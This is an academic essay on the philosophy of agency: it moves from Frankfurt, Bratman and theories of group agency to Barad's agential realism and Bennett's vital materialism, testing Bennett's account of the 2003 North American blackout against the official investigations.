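Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, had already described the kind of inner division that Korsgaard's deliberator has to settle. An addict who hates his addiction wants the drug and also wants not to take it, but he sides with the second desire. Frankfurt called this taking of sides a second-order volition, meaning a desire about which of one's desires should lead to action. When the addict gives in, he does something he wanted to do, but from a desire he didn't want to act on.

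Frankfurt contrasts the unwilling addict with a wanton, an addict who has the same cravings but doesn't care which of them he acts on. A wanton may reason very well about where to find the drug, but he never asks whether his desires are worth having. As *Frankfurt's Theory* explains, only persons have second-order volitions, so only persons can have free will. A man whom nobody is restraining may be free to act as he likes and still lack free will, because he is moved by a desire he would rather not act on.

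But a second-order volition is still a desire. The unwilling addict may have picked up his disgust at drugs from his father without ever thinking about it, and it isn't clear why the disgust should be more truly his than the craving. A third desire about the second would raise the same question.

The American philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000) that adult human beings pursue purposes but also reflect on their motives, make plans and policies in advance, and see themselves as agents who start projects and later finish them. A policy is a general plan for a certain kind of situation, such as never answering an angry email on the same day. According to a review of his collected essays, *Structures of Agency*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Bratman gives some policies special authority because, on a broadly Lockean view, they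 help to make someone the same person over time, so when these policies control a desire, it is fair to say that the person controls the desire.

Bratman's *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (2017) gives the example of someone who plans to earn a law degree. The plan settles what she will do, so she needn't ask every morning whether to study law. It also raises questions about how to carry it out and rules out options that don't fit. If she moves from criminal law to tort law, the larger plan still connects her earlier work with what she does next. Davidson could use one desire and one belief to explain why a man flips a switch, but earning a law degree takes thousands of actions that make sense only together.

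Bratman wants to explain all this without "a little person in the head" who controls the agent. He compares someone carrying out a plan with two people acting together. Someone who decides in the morning how to handle an interview that evening relies on still having the intention then, and when evening comes she picks up the plan where she left it. He stresses that there is only one agent here and that the comparison is partial, since her evening thoughts can't affect her morning ones.

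Bratman's view has a doubtful consequence for people who switch between options they can't rank. The French philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre described a young man torn between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. Suppose he decides to stay and later decides to fight, though he has learned nothing new and still can't rank the two. Bratman thinks he governs himself at each moment but less well over time than if he had stayed. Yet sticking to his first choice just because he made it first wouldn't obviously put him more in charge of his life.

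Bratman makes the agent out of psychological links like those Parfit described, such as carrying out an earlier intention, so his account does not restore the deep self that Parfit rejected.

### Agents larger and smaller than a human being

Parfit could still say that if unity only serves to coordinate action, individual human beings have no special claim to it. Korsgaard partly agrees, saying that "there are agents of different sizes in the world" and that a group that needs to act as a unit has to form itself into a sort of person. But she considers the human body the basic kind of agent, given present technology.

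Carol Rovane, in *The Bounds of Agency* (1998), holds that a person exists wherever there is a commitment to overall rational unity within a rational point of view, and she gives the body no such privilege. Roughly, this is a commitment to bring together the relevant beliefs and aims, remove contradictions, rank the aims and act on the result. According to a review in *Metapsychology*, Rovane keeps Locke's distinction between a person and a human animal but replaces his unity of consciousness with this commitment.

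Suppose two sisters run a restaurant. They keep one budget and argue about the menu until they share one view, and each acts on that view when the other is away. On Rovane's account, if they do this thoroughly enough, they are one agent with two bodies as far as the restaurant is concerned. Some of what each sister thinks and does now belongs to that larger agent, so her own point of view covers somewhat less than a whole human being.

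Conversely, Rovane's account allows for two agents in one man. A prosecutor might enforce harsh sentencing rules by day and campaign against them at night, keeping each set of aims in good order and never trying to reconcile them. He could then be two agents if each side had its own commitment to unity. Locke's day person and night person were distinct because they didn't share a consciousness, but on Rovane's account the prosecutor can be two agents even if he remembers everything he does.

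Korsgaard's point about the body raises a problem for this view. A trial and a protest will sometimes fall on the same evening, and one body can't attend both. Rovane could reply that a timetable may settle such clashes, just as flatmates take turns in a kitchen without becoming one person. It is harder to say what a court should do if the campaigner commits a crime, since it can't imprison him without imprisoning the prosecutor. It is also unclear how such agents begin. A commitment seems to need somebody to make it, but the larger agent doesn't exist until the sisters have made theirs.

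List and Pettit, in *Group agency* (2011), defend the more familiar claim that companies, churches and states can be agents over and above their members. According to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), they set three conditions for agency, each necessary and together sufficient. An agent must have states that represent how things are, states that motivate it, and the capacity to process both and act on them. For example, a company may believe its sales are falling, aim to raise them, and therefore cut its prices.

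*Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit, 2003) had already argued against the sceptical view that "the company believes" is just shorthand for what its directors believe. It used a problem from the study of courts. Suppose three judges must decide whether a builder is liable for breaking a contract. She is liable only if there was a valid contract and she broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Broken? | Liable? |
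|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority's three answers contradict one another. The court could vote on the first two questions and let the verdict follow, but it would then find the builder liable although two of the three judges think she isn't. Or it could vote only on the verdict, but then it might have no consistent reasons to give her. Pettit argues that any group with declared purposes will run into this problem and must make itself consistent as a group. If the court votes on the first two questions, its view can't simply be shorthand for its members' views, because most of them reject the verdict.

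The procedure gives judges an incentive to misreport their beliefs. Judge B, who thinks the builder shouldn't pay, could pretend to believe that there was no valid contract. The court would then declare the contract invalid even though two judges privately think it valid. If this happens often, it becomes doubtful whether the court has beliefs or only makes announcements. That is a good reason to examine how a particular group works, but it doesn't show that no group could be an agent.

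### Which posthumanist claims bear on this

Latour said that the US Air Force, not the B-52, flies. List and Pettit could agree that the Air Force acts, but for a different reason. Its officers collect reports, set aims and choose missions by established procedures. The Air Force needs runways and fuel, but they have no part in forming its beliefs or aims. Latour's citizen-gun doesn't meet the three conditions as a unit, since it has no beliefs or aims apart from the man's. Latour is right that the gun changed what the man wanted, but a person can be one agent whatever caused his desires.

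Foucault and Hayles argued that the human subject has a history and no fixed essence. Korsgaard can accept this entirely. A state also has no essence, and its constitution could have been different, but it can still sign treaties and owe money. She doesn't need a permanent boundary around the body either. She says that the basic unit of action might change if technology did, so Haraway's cyborg or Bateson's blind man with his stick need not be much of a problem for her.

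Foucault's work on discipline is more awkward for Korsgaard and Frankfurt. A man's school might have taught him to work very long hours and to approve of himself for doing so. He wants to be moved by his desire to work, so he passes Frankfurt's test, and the approval feels like his own. Korsgaard admits that worries about free will make it hard to tell whether people have changed themselves or outside forces have changed them. This difficulty casts doubt on whether the man is the source of his acts, but not on whether he is a single agent.

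It would be a more serious objection if deliberation itself were spread across many people and tools. Suppose a hospital program ranks the possible treatments for a patient. A pharmacist rules one out because it reacts with another drug, an insurer's rule excludes a second, and a doctor who has four minutes prescribes what is left. If the doctor weighs these considerations herself and could overrule the others, their contributions are only advice. If nobody weighs them all, a treatment is still chosen, although no human being occupies the single standpoint that Korsgaard describes.

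A defender of the practical account of unity can say that the hospital is the agent, as long as it has ways of noticing when its rules conflict and correcting them. This drops the assumption that an agent is always a human being but keeps the requirement that an agent be unified. If the hospital has no such procedures, it may be better to say that several agents acted separately and a prescription resulted, much as a price results from many people buying and selling. To refute the account, a posthumanist would need a case where conflicts between reasons are properly resolved but no person or group resolves them from one point of view.

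Korsgaard's discussion of split brains describes something fairly close to such a case. When the left half turns the neck to look at something, the right half feels the tug and looks too, so the two coordinate without any common subject of experience. Korsgaard still counts this as unity of agency, because the two halves share a body and have to work together. But adjusting to a tug on the neck isn't deliberating. If much of what people call deciding consists of similar adjustments, the single standpoint may be how people think of their choices rather than what produces them.

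Korsgaard could accept that result, since she claims only that people must see themselves as one agent when they choose. It is a bigger problem for Bratman, List and Pettit. They hold that plans and procedures actually guide what agents do, which a psychologist or an auditor might find to be false.

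## Barad's agential realism, 2003 to 2007

In *Posthumanist Performativity* (2003), Karen Barad, an American feminist theorist with a doctorate in theoretical particle physics, argues that separate things come into being only through the relations between them. Barad calls this theory agential realism and developed it at length in the book *Meeting the Universe Halfway* (2007). Barad rejects a starting point that Latour shares with List and Pettit, despite their disagreement about what can be an agent. All three begin with existing things, such as judges, guns and runways, and ask what they do in combination.

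Barad traces the belief in separate things with their own properties to the ancient Greek atomist Democritus, and thinks liberal social theory relies on it too. In that theory, individuals with their own attributes exist first, and laws and governments then represent them. Macpherson's self-owner, who enters relations only when he chooses to, is an individual of this kind. If Barad is right, neither he nor anything else is bounded in the way liberals suppose.

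Barad also disagreed with other critics of the liberal subject. The American philosopher Judith Butler had described gender as something people repeatedly do rather than something they have, an idea known as performativity. Barad liked the emphasis on doing but thought that Butler still treated matter as a passive product of language. The 2003 paper begins, "Language has been granted too much power." To give matter an active part, Barad turned to the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, one of the founders of quantum mechanics.

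### From measurement to what exists

To measure a particle's position, an experimenter needs an apparatus with a fixed part. Barad's example is a ruler nailed to a fixed table. To measure the particle's momentum (its mass times its velocity), the experimenter needs a movable part, whose recoil shows how hard the particle struck it. A part that is free to recoil can't also serve as the fixed point, so the experimenter has to choose between measuring position and measuring momentum.

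Werner Heisenberg's uncertainty principle gives the exact limit: Δx × Δp ≥ ħ/2, where Δx is the spread in a particle's position, Δp is the spread in its momentum, and ħ is a very small constant of nature. Barad reads Bohr as saying that "position" has no meaning without an arrangement of fixed parts, so without one the particle has no exact position for physicists to discover.

*Barad, Bohr, and quantum mechanics* (Faye and Jaksland, 2021) describes a result that makes this easier to believe. If physicists measure a particle's position, then its momentum, then its position again, the two position readings are uncorrelated. The instruments don't seem to be recording values that the particle already had.

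Barad thought Bohr had concentrated on what physicists can know and neglected what his insight implied about what exists. Barad argues that if a position reading can't belong to the particle alone, it belongs to the particle and the apparatus together. Barad calls this whole a phenomenon, and holds that phenomena, rather than particles and rulers, are the basic units of reality. Barad describes them as "relations without preexisting relata", where relata are the things a relation connects. Barad coined the word "intra-action" for such a relation because "interaction" suggests that two separate things meet and affect each other.

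A measurement still has to be of something, so the object and the instrument must differ in some way. According to Barad, the physical arrangement produces this difference by making an "agential cut". The object is on one side of the cut, and the instrument on which it leaves a mark is on the other. The cut also settles that the object counts as the cause and the mark as the effect. Descartes, by contrast, thought the line between subject and object existed before any measurement.

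Barad illustrates this with light. When light passes through two narrow slits, it forms a pattern of bright and dark bands on a screen, as waves would. But there is also evidence that light consists of particles, called photons, and a particle can only go through one slit at a time. If physicists modify the apparatus to detect which slit each photon goes through, the bands disappear. So light seems to be a wave in one experiment and a particle in the other, which looks like a contradiction.

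If light behaves as a wave in one experiment and as a particle in another, that is a contradiction only if both results describe the same independent thing. Barad, following Bohr, says that each result describes light together with a particular apparatus. The two arrangements make different cuts, so "wave" is meaningful in one and "particle" in the other. Davidson's man at the switch did one thing that we can describe in several ways, whereas for Barad, moving from "wave" to "particle" requires rebuilding the apparatus, which produces a different phenomenon.

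The example supports the claim that some properties depend on the arrangement well, but it gives less support to the claim that there are no independent objects. Water freezes in some conditions and boils in others, and nobody concludes that there was no water beforehand. Light might similarly exist all along with the capacity to behave in either way.

### Agency without an owner

Barad extends this account beyond laboratories. An apparatus, in Barad's sense, is any material practice that draws boundaries, and it has no fixed outer edge. Intra-actions need not involve people. Because such practices produce the line between human and nonhuman, Barad thinks a theory shouldn't assume that line at the start.

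For Barad, agency is therefore "an enactment, not something that someone or something has". It consists in the continual redrawing of the boundaries between things. Barad criticises the sociologist of science Andrew Pickering for treating agency as a property of individual entities, whether humans, weather systems, scallops or stereos. The same criticism would apply to anyone who concluded from Callon's study that the scallops had agency of their own. Barad also goes further than Jane Bennett, who distributes the agency behind the North American blackout of 2003 among the many parts of a power grid.

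Barad's account of agency doesn't fit any of the three ordinary senses of the word. Even efficacy, the weakest, belongs to something, such as the branch that fell across the road. For Barad, the branch counts as a cause only once some arrangement has separated it from its effects. Some machine-learning theorists make the milder claim that whether a system is an agent depends on the frame of reference.

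Barad keeps responsibility even without an agent who has it, and ties it to boundaries. Every cut excludes something, as an arrangement that fixes position excludes momentum. Barad argues that these exclusions also prevent intra-actions from fully determining what happens next, so boundaries can always be drawn differently. This possibility brings a responsibility "to contest and rework what matters and what is excluded from mattering".

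In the 2007 book, Barad applies this to ultrasound scans in pregnancy. The screen shows a fetus with a clear outline and very little of the woman around it. Barad argues that the scanner, together with medicine, law and politics, helps to make the fetus into a separate individual and leaves out the pregnant woman, rather than simply revealing an individual who was separate all along. On this account, doctors and legislators are responsible for what they do with that boundary, as well as for the image's accuracy.

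### Does the physics support it?

Faye and Jaksland argue that Barad misreads Bohr. They say Bohr used "phenomenon" to mean what physicists observe under specified experimental conditions. On their reading, he took atomic objects and instruments to be real before they interacted, and denied only that the objects had a definite position or momentum independently of the experiment. Barad names the philosopher Henry Folse as also reading Bohr as a realist, but in Folse's reading, Bohr believed that atoms exist whether or not anyone observes them, which is incompatible with Barad's theory.

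Faye and Jaksland also deny that Bohr wanted to abolish the distinction between the knower and the known. For Bohr, something counts as an experiment only if physicists can explain to others what they did and what they found, which requires people who know something and can report it in ordinary language. Bohr also thought that the experimenter chooses the arrangement but can't influence what then happens in it.

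Barad said in 2003 that the theory elaborates on views Bohr had left implicit, which weakens part of this criticism. In *Decoherence, appearance, and reality in agential realism*, Jaksland also mentions that the philosopher Don Howard's more recent interpretation of Bohr is closer to Barad's. Even if Barad misread Bohr, the theory could still be true, but Barad couldn't then rely on Bohr's authority to support it.

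A more important question is whether quantum mechanics requires agential realism. In the 2007 book, Barad claims to set out issues "that quantum physics forces us to confront". Faye and Jaksland respond with the theory that the physicist David Bohm published in 1952. In Bohm's theory, particles always have definite positions, and an extra equation describes how a wave guides their movement. When the two-slit experiment is done with electrons, each electron goes through one slit, and the guiding wave, which goes through both, accounts for the bands. A drawback is that distant particles can affect one another instantly. Bohm's theory makes the same predictions as standard quantum mechanics, so no experiment that agrees with those predictions can show that separate individuals don't exist.

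Faye and Jaksland also doubt whether Barad's own version is coherent. In quantum mechanics, two systems are entangled when their joint state can't be captured by describing each one separately. Barad holds that an object and its measuring instrument become entangled and stay that way after the measurement. But this leaves unclear why the instrument shows one definite value rather than another. The physicist Carlo Rovelli, whose interpretation Barad considers similar, says that a value is definite only relative to a particular observer, and treats the entangled state as a bookkeeping device. Barad can't adopt this solution without giving up the claim that the entangled whole is what fundamentally exists.

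In 2022, Thomas Everth and Laura Gurney objected to Barad's step from particles to social life. They argued that large objects constantly become entangled with the air, light and other matter around them. This process, called decoherence, hides quantum effects almost immediately, which is why nobody sees a table in two places. They concluded that tables and people have definite properties of their own, whatever may be true of electrons.

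Jaksland defends Barad here, although he and Faye had criticised the theory two years earlier. He distinguishes an object that really has one definite but unknown property from an object that only looks that way to an observer who ignores its surroundings. Decoherence alone produces only the appearance. For the property to be really definite, one must also assume that the quantum state collapses into a single outcome, which Barad denies. So the world could be one entangled whole at every scale and still look like a collection of separate things.

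This rescues the theory as an account of what fundamentally exists but makes it less useful to social scientists. If people and tables behave almost exactly as they would if they were separate, it is hard to see what a sociologist gains from knowing they are not separate. Jaksland leaves that question open.

Some readers think Barad uses quantum physics only to expose assumptions that people hadn't noticed. In *Phenomenon and Thing*, for example, Bryant takes it to illustrate a more general idea about how things come to have their properties. This reading is easier to defend, and the ultrasound example still works on it, since one can see without knowing any physics that a scan leaves the woman out. But Barad rejects mere analogies between particles and people, and without the physics there is much less reason to accept that separate things don't exist before their relations.

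### What does the relating?

In Barad's account, things do not exist before their relations in the way that two people exist before they marry, so it is unclear what does the intra-acting.

Bryant's everyday examples don't help much, because they show that things get many of their properties from relations, which most philosophers would accept, but not that things get their existence from relations. He imagines an astronaut who weighs 125 pounds on Earth and 47.1 on Mars. He rightly says that her weight isn't a fixed property of her body, because it also depends on the planet. But she and Mars both existed before she landed. Bryant also describes his grandfather, who worked on tugboats for most of his life and walked with his feet wide apart even on land. The sea and the man's muscles produced that walk together, but he existed before he went to sea.

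In *Intra-actions*, a magazine interview with Kleinman, Barad said that individuals "do not not exist" but are not individually determinate. Jaksland offers a more precise reading, in which a single entangled whole is fundamental and individuals are divisions that arise within it. They are roughly like two whirlpools in a river, which form from the same current and have a real boundary between them for as long as it lasts.

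That answers the objection, but it changes the theory somewhat, because something now comes before the relations, as water comes before whirlpools. It also leaves open why the whole divides in one place rather than another. In a laboratory, Barad can point to the arrangement of the apparatus. Faye and Jaksland, following the philosopher Arne Johan Vetlesen, complain that Barad never sufficiently explains how intra-actions produce these divisions, especially outside the laboratory.

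Harman, in *Agential and Speculative Realism*, doubts that Barad's position is realism, since realists usually hold that the world exists independently of the human mind. Barad can reasonably reply that intra-actions don't need human beings. As Bryant points out, methane rains on Saturn's moon Titan whether or not anybody knows about it. Barad denies only that the methane is independent of everything else.

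Barad has more trouble explaining how anything stays the same over time. Jaksland discusses an experiment on spin from Barad's 2007 book. Spin is a property that takes one of two values, up or down, when physicists measure it in a given direction. A device deflects particles with spin down into a detector and particles with spin up into a second, identical device, where every one comes out as up again. The obvious explanation is that each particle kept its spin between the devices. On Jaksland's reading, Barad says instead that the second device creates a new phenomenon, in which the particle emerges anew with the same value.

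If the same is true of people, there is no underlying person for anyone to trace from Monday to Friday. Parfit also rejected a deep self, but he described the memories and intentions that link a person's earlier and later life. Barad could say that memories, signatures and court records reproduce the same person each time, much as the second device reproduces the spin. That is not absurd, and it is fairly close to Locke's idea that "person" is a term for assigning blame. But Barad would then need to say which of these practices make it fair to hold someone to a promise, and a general theory of cuts doesn't do that.

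### Who has to answer for the cuts?

In *Conversing with the Unexpected*, Meißner finds a paradox in Barad's ethics. Barad denies that any human subject exists before its relations, but the request to notice exclusions and redraw boundaries is addressed to humans, since a scallop can't act on it. Even the wish to recognise nonhuman agency belongs to a particular kind of subject, which European philosophy, capitalism and colonialism helped to form.

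In an early paper by Barad, which Meißner quotes, the experimenter chooses the cut, so it is easy to see whom to hold responsible. By 2007 Barad had given this up and wrote that we are responsible for the cuts we help to make "not because we do the choosing", but because we are an active part of the world's becoming. This can't be enough to explain why the physicist should answer for the experiment, because the detector is also an active part of the world's becoming, and nobody holds it responsible.

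In the interview with Kleinman, Barad redefines responsibility as "response-ability", which means inviting and enabling others to respond. This extends responsibility well beyond humans, and it may be a good ideal for a scientist who works with animals. But responding differs from answering for oneself. A slime mould responds to food, and a driver who swerves responds to a branch, but only the driver can explain why he did it and admit that he was going too fast. Barad also insists, in a 2007 passage that Meißner quotes, that recognising nonhuman agency "does not lessen human accountability". That claim only makes sense if people can be accountable in a way that slime moulds can't.

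Meißner accepts the paradox. She borrows Bohr's idea that two descriptions can exclude each other yet both be necessary, and suggests applying it to the human subject. One description shows how history and language produce people who can deliberate and make demands. The other places those people back among many other active things. She adds that critics of the human subject still need it, because they could not criticise anything without being such subjects themselves.

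Barad could accept a version of this. If agential cuts make real differences within a phenomenon, some of them could produce beings who give reasons and can be held to them, even without a prior essence. Korsgaard similarly holds that agents have to constitute themselves. But she explains that this requires a way of settling conflicts between motives, whereas Barad gives the same account of agency for a physicist and a photon.

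## Bennett's vital materialism and the 2003 blackout

Jane Bennett's work is easier to apply outside the laboratory than Barad's because it begins with ordinary things such as trash, food, metal and electricity. In *Vibrant Matter*, Bennett (2010) argues that people wrongly regard such things as passive. Her motive is partly political, as she has what she calls a hunch that seeing matter as dead encourages people to consume and waste on a scale that is ruining the earth.

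Bennett calls her alternative vital materialism. She uses "vitality" to mean a thing's capacity to get in the way of human plans and to behave in ways nobody designed, not a soul or life force inside it. A landfill, for example, gives off methane long after people have thrown their rubbish away. Bennett sets aside what is special about human beings, "at least for a while and up to a point", to concentrate on what everything else contributes.

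### Striving bodies and assemblages

Bennett takes her account of bodies from the seventeenth-century Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza, who held that everything strives to go on existing. In a simple body, this striving amounts to little more than inertia. A complex body has to maintain a certain pattern of motion and rest among its parts, and continually compensate as other bodies disturb it. One way is to combine with other bodies. Spinoza thought a body becomes more capable as it gains ways of affecting others and being affected by them.

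Bennett concludes that the power to act belongs to groupings and "an actant never really acts alone". She says her own sentences came from her memories and intentions, but also from her intestinal bacteria, her glasses, her blood sugar, a plastic keyboard and the birdsong outside her window.

She borrows the term "assemblage" from the French thinkers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. An assemblage is a temporary grouping of diverse elements that has effects none of them has alone. No element controls the whole, though some matter more than others, and each keeps an impulse of its own that may work against the rest. One of Bennett's examples is a coffee house, with its people, insects, smells, ink, caffeine and chairs. It usually produces little more than a pleasant mood, but the cafés of Sartre's Paris helped to produce a philosophical movement.

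Bennett therefore distrusts the search for a single cause. She asks whether George W. Bush or Osama bin Laden caused the American invasion of Iraq, and answers that over any stretch of time many partial causes overlap and effects feed back into their causes. She counts human intentions among these causes but denies that they are always the most important.

This is a weaker claim than it sounds. Bennett told Khan in *Agency, Nature and Emergent Properties*, an interview about the book, that she does not mean "the strong kind of agency traditionally attributed to humans or God". She also said that a human being differs from a stone, but that neither has "real agency" when considered alone. The agency she attributes to things is mostly efficacy, which is why some critics complain that she has made the word "agency" trivial.

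Bennett defends keeping the word "agency" by arguing that nobody really knows what human agency is, so nobody can be sure that nonhuman things work in a fundamentally different way. But people can often tell two things apart without being able to explain either. They knew that birds fly and stones don't long before anyone understood how wings work. Bennett grants that humans can form intentions and reflect on what they have done, and a stone shows no sign of doing either.

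### The blackout as Bennett tells it

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, a power failure that began in Ohio spread across the north-eastern United States and into Canada. It affected 50 million people and shut down over 100 power plants, including 22 nuclear reactors. The power grid is Bennett's main example of an assemblage. She says its members include coal, sweat, computer programs, profit motives, legislation, wire and wood.

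In her account, several generators in Ohio and Michigan first disconnected for unrelated reasons, which changed how power flowed through the lines. A brush fire then burnt one line, and several others touched trees. Each loss put more load on the remaining lines. Generators have protective devices that disconnect them before they are damaged, so each disconnection increased the strain on the rest. In one minute, twenty generators along Lake Erie dropped out.

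Bennett gives reactive power a large part in the blackout. In the grid's alternating current, voltage and current rise and fall in waves. When the two waves are in step, the power does useful work, such as lighting a lamp. Electric motors also need magnetic fields, which draw current that is out of step with the voltage. Engineers call the power associated with this current reactive power. It doesn't turn the motor, but without enough of it the voltage sags across the whole system. It also fades over distance, so power companies have to generate it near where it is used.

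According to Bennett, deregulation made reactive power scarce. A 1992 law separated the production of electricity from its distribution, which allowed utilities to buy power from distant plants. This long-distance trade loaded the lines more heavily, which used up more reactive power. Plants could have produced extra, but they would then have had less ordinary power to sell, and under the new rules the transmission companies couldn't compel them. Bennett calls the result a tragedy of the commons, in which everyone draws on a shared resource and nobody has a reason to replenish it.

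She also emphasises that electricity can be unpredictable, writing that it sometimes "chooses its path on the spot". When the lines along the southern shore of Lake Erie disconnected, the power that had been flowing through them reversed direction and ran in a giant loop through Pennsylvania, New York, Ontario and Michigan.

The word "chooses" is misleading. Current divides among the available paths according to their electrical properties, and grid operators already had a program that calculated where it would go, using a model of 55,000 lines and transformers. The power took a route that its buyers and sellers had not agreed on, and it had efficacy on a huge scale, but it had no goal and no alternatives to choose from.

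Bennett concludes that blame "will not quite stick" to a grouping like this. She notes that FirstEnergy, the Ohio company at the centre of the blackout, was all too eager to hear that nobody was to blame. Even so, she finds it hard to hold its energy traders responsible in the strongest or most punitive sense, because individuals are "simply incapable of bearing full responsibility for their effects".

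### An hour and a half without alarms

Two official investigations had reported on the blackout six years before Bennett's book came out. The U.S. and Canadian governments ran one, which produced the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), the industry body that set standards for the grid, ran the other. Both concentrated on FirstEnergy's control room, where a program was supposed to sound an alarm whenever something important on the grid changed.

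| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:31 | A large FirstEnergy generator on Lake Erie shuts down |
| 14:14 | The alarm program stops working |
| 14:41 | The main computer running the alarms fails |
| 14:54 | Its backup fails |
| 15:05 | A first major line touches a tree and disconnects |
| 15:08 | Technicians restart the main computer, but the alarms stay frozen |
| 15:32 | A second major line touches a tree and disconnects |
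| 15:41 | A third does the same |
| 15:42 | An operator tells the technicians that the alarms are not working |
| 16:05 | A fourth major line disconnects, and the failure begins to spread beyond Ohio |

According to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004), the alarm program failed because of a race condition, an error that depends on the exact timing of two processes. A coding mistake allowed both processes to write to the same data at once, which corrupted the data and sent the program into an endless loop. Engineers from GE Energy, which had made the software, took about eight weeks to find the error in roughly a million lines of code. They could reproduce it only by deliberately slowing the system, since the two processes had to coincide within milliseconds.

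The program gave no sign that it had stopped. The rest of the system kept collecting accurate measurements, and the operators could have checked them screen by screen if they had known they needed to. But they took the lack of alarms to mean that all was well. When a neighbouring company rang at 14:32 about a line that had briefly disconnected, the operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report. FirstEnergy's technicians knew by then or soon afterwards that computers were failing, but they didn't tell the operators. NERC points out that scores of routine alarms would normally have come through in that time, so their absence was a warning.

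The Midwest Independent System Operator, the company responsible for monitoring the wider region, didn't notice either. The task force found that an analyst there had switched off the automatic trigger of a program that estimates the state of the grid while he fixed a problem with the program. He forgot to switch the trigger back on and went to lunch. When his colleagues discovered this at about 14:40, the program still couldn't produce an estimate, because it was treating a line in southern Ohio as working when a tree had put it out of service.

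Bennett doesn't mention the failed alarm. Her notes cite the task force's first timeline, from September 2003, which came out before GE's engineers had found the error. The task force's *Interim Report* (2003) followed in November and its final report in April 2004, so by 2010 she could have used either. The alarm supports her theory better than the electricity does, because nobody intended the error, it made an enormous difference, and what the operators could notice and decide depended on it.

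The people involved disagreed about how much to blame the software. In February 2004, GE Energy (2004) denied that its software had caused the blackout and said that operators had access to accurate information. Accurate measurements were available, but they were little help to operators who didn't know they needed to check them. A GE manager later told The Register that the software had run for more than three million hours without the error appearing, and doubted that more testing would have found it. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International, disagreed, saying that the makers of critical systems were ignoring a large body of research on how to build reliable software.

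### What the investigators counted as a cause

The task force began with a dictionary definition of a cause as something that produces an effect, then narrowed it by linking causes to "the entities whose duties and responsibilities were to anticipate and prepare" for things going wrong. It identified four groups of causes. FirstEnergy had not understood how weak its own system was, especially around Cleveland and Akron. It did not know what was happening on its lines that afternoon. It had let trees grow too close to its lines. And the organisations that oversaw the grid had failed to give it effective help diagnosing the problem.

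NERC went further and denied that the causes were "inanimate events" such as an alarm failing or a tree touching a line. "Blaming a tree for contacting a line serves no useful purpose," it added, since the responsibility lay with the people who were supposed to keep trees and lines apart. It treated the alarm the same way, listing as causes FirstEnergy's inability to detect that its alarms had failed, the technicians' silence, and their failure to test the alarms properly after the restart.

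NERC also required each cause to be necessary for the blackout and all of them together to be sufficient. The tree contacts easily meet the first requirement, because without them those three lines would almost certainly have stayed in service. The software error has a good claim to meet it too. NERC still left such things off its list because it also wanted causes that people could have prevented and could now correct, which is a separate requirement from necessity or sufficiency.

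Bennett and the investigators largely answer different questions. Bennett asks what produced the blackout, and any full answer has to include trees, heat, software and the behaviour of alternating current. The investigators asked who could have prevented it. Similarly, a doctor and an inspector can both be right when the doctor says a factory worker died from loss of blood and the inspector says he died because the owner had removed the guard from a machine.

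NERC's remark about the tree makes sense as an answer to the second question but is false as an answer to the first. Bennett risks the opposite mistake when she doubts whether anyone can be held responsible for the blackout because so many things produced it. The number of things that contributed to a result doesn't settle what each person owed to others beforehand. The technicians could have told the operators about the computer failures regardless of the trees.

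Bennett's claim about full responsibility is hard to dispute if "full" means "sole", but neither investigation gave anyone sole responsibility. The task force spread it over FirstEnergy, two regional coordinators and the bodies that wrote and enforced the standards. It mostly named organisations rather than individuals, which also fits what List and Pettit say about group agents. Some people at FirstEnergy knew that the computers had failed, but the company had no procedure for telling the others who needed to know. A single technician might reasonably deny fault for this, but the company could hardly do so.

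### Where the accounts conflict

Bennett's account contradicts the investigators' on some points. She says that one cause of the blackout was a shortage of reactive power. The task force agreed that there was too little of it but said that this "was not a cause in itself", and blamed FirstEnergy's management of it instead. The disagreement seems to be about more than the word "cause", because the task force's computer models showed that at 15:05, just before the first major line touched a tree, the grid could still have withstood any one of more than 800 possible failures, including the loss of that line. The task force took this to rule out several explanations, including low reactive output from independent power producers, which is close to what Bennett describes. NERC likewise found that the Cleveland area was dangerously near voltage collapse, but that no such collapse started the blackout.

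One detail does fit her account. Early that afternoon, a FirstEnergy operator called power plants to ask for more reactive power. Several replied that they were at or near their limits, and nobody asked them to cut their ordinary power output so they could produce more reactive power. The reason may have been money, or the operator may not have thought the situation serious enough. FirstEnergy's staff said afterwards that low voltages were not unusual on high-demand days.

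The brush fire is doubtful too. Bennett probably means the line in southern Ohio that failed at 14:02, since the timeline she used begins then. The task force's final report attributes that failure to a tree. It adds that losing the line had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy's system and mattered only because it disrupted the regional coordinator's software. Bennett also says that investigators still do not understand why the blackout stopped spreading, although the same report has a section on why it did.

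These errors don't refute her theory, since she could replace the fire with the alarm program and still have an assemblage. But they show that calling something an assemblage doesn't identify which members made the difference. To find that out, the investigators ran models with one component removed or restored at a time. When they put the generator lost at 13:31 back into the model, for example, the dangerous overloads disappeared. Such tests are compatible with Bennett's theory, and she says that power is unevenly distributed within an assemblage, but she offers no method for measuring that distribution.

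### Does the theory widen the search?

Bennett denies that she excuses anyone from responsibility. She says a theory of distributed agency "broadens the range of places to look for sources" of harm. She would look at selfish intentions, energy policy, Americans' heavy use of electricity, urban sprawl, wildfires and unstable flows of current, among other places.

The official inquiries had gaps that support Bennett's argument. The four groups of causes do not include the 1992 law, and the task force's members included the chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, the agency that Bennett says got the law passed. An inquiry that starts from people's existing duties is also likely to miss harm that occurs when everyone does their duty. But the task force did question the rules themselves. It said that NERC was not independent of the industry it represented and had no power to enforce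 its standards, and it called for mandatory rules with substantial penalties.

The media scholar Sean Cubitt (2010), in *Problems with Bennett's Vibrant Matter*, argued that Bennett's search was still too narrow because it left out the deregulated energy market. He attributed the blackout to a conflict between supplying electricity and making a profit from it. He compared it with California, which had one serious rolling blackout before it deregulated its market and 38 more before regulation returned in June 2001. In his view, FirstEnergy's untrimmed trees and faulty software show what happens when a company cares only about its share price.

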